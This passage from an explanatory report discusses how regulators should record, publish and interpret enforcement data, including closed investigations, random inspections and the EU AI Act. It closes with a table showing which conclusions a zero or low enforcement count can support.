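- one entry for each enforcement action, giving the party, the article of law, the dates of the conduct, discovery and decision, any appeal, and links to later proceedings against the same party

Much of this would already be in a regulator's files. The random inspection costs the most, but it also provides the baseline for judging the effect of a first fine. Informal contacts matter because outsiders rarely see them. For example, WilmerHale says New York's department may first contact a company with a request for information or a cease-and-desist notice, and neither would appear in a count of penalties.

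Regulators should publish their reasons for closing investigations as well as the number they close. In April 2026, the SEC disclosed that it had closed 1,095 matters in which it had investigated possible violations, none of which were included in its results. Many regulators publish less than this, but without a breakdown, readers cannot tell how many matters the SEC closed because the case was weak, because the firm had fixed the problem, or because the SEC's priorities had changed.

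The best objection to publishing the test results is that firms would learn how unlikely the regulator is to catch them. A regulator can reduce this risk by repairing a faulty complaint line before it publishes. If the results stay secret, nobody outside can tell whether the regulator is working.

The regulator should not define the measures alone. Velikonja argues that agencies under pressure from Congress choose figures that protect their budgets, and proposes that outsiders develop common indicators. She also urges agencies to share raw data. When she wrote, US banking regulators did so, but the SEC had no public database of its actions. Common definitions would be especially useful under the EU's AI Act, because the Commission and national authorities share enforcement.

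### Sentences that match the evidence

A careful statement that no enforcement actions have been recorded gives the date and unit of the count, along with the check that most limits what the count can show.

| Evidence | A sentence it supports | A sentence that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Only a count of zero | "No enforcement actions were on record at this date, and the reason is unknown." | "Firms are obeying the law." |
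| The AI Act, four months after the Commission gained its fining powers | "The Commission had issued no fines by 6 December 2026, and few cases could have finished by then." | "The Commission is unwilling to enforce the Act." |
| New York's hiring law, July 2023 to June 2025 | "Enforcement was rare, but most test complaints never reached the department, so the record is weak evidence of compliance." | "Most employers ignored the law." |
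| US health privacy rules, June 2006 | "The office had corrected thousands of cases without a fine and had rarely looked beyond complaints." | "Voluntary compliance was working." |
| 300 randomly chosen chatbots, all with a notice | "The violation rate on this list is probably below 1%." | "Fear of fines made companies add the notice." |

A report of a Bayesian calculation should give the range of results, because a single percentage hides the assumptions. For the New York-like findings, it could say, "Depending on the assumptions, the chance that violations are common is between 27% and 97%." A range that wide is a good reason to inspect a random sample.
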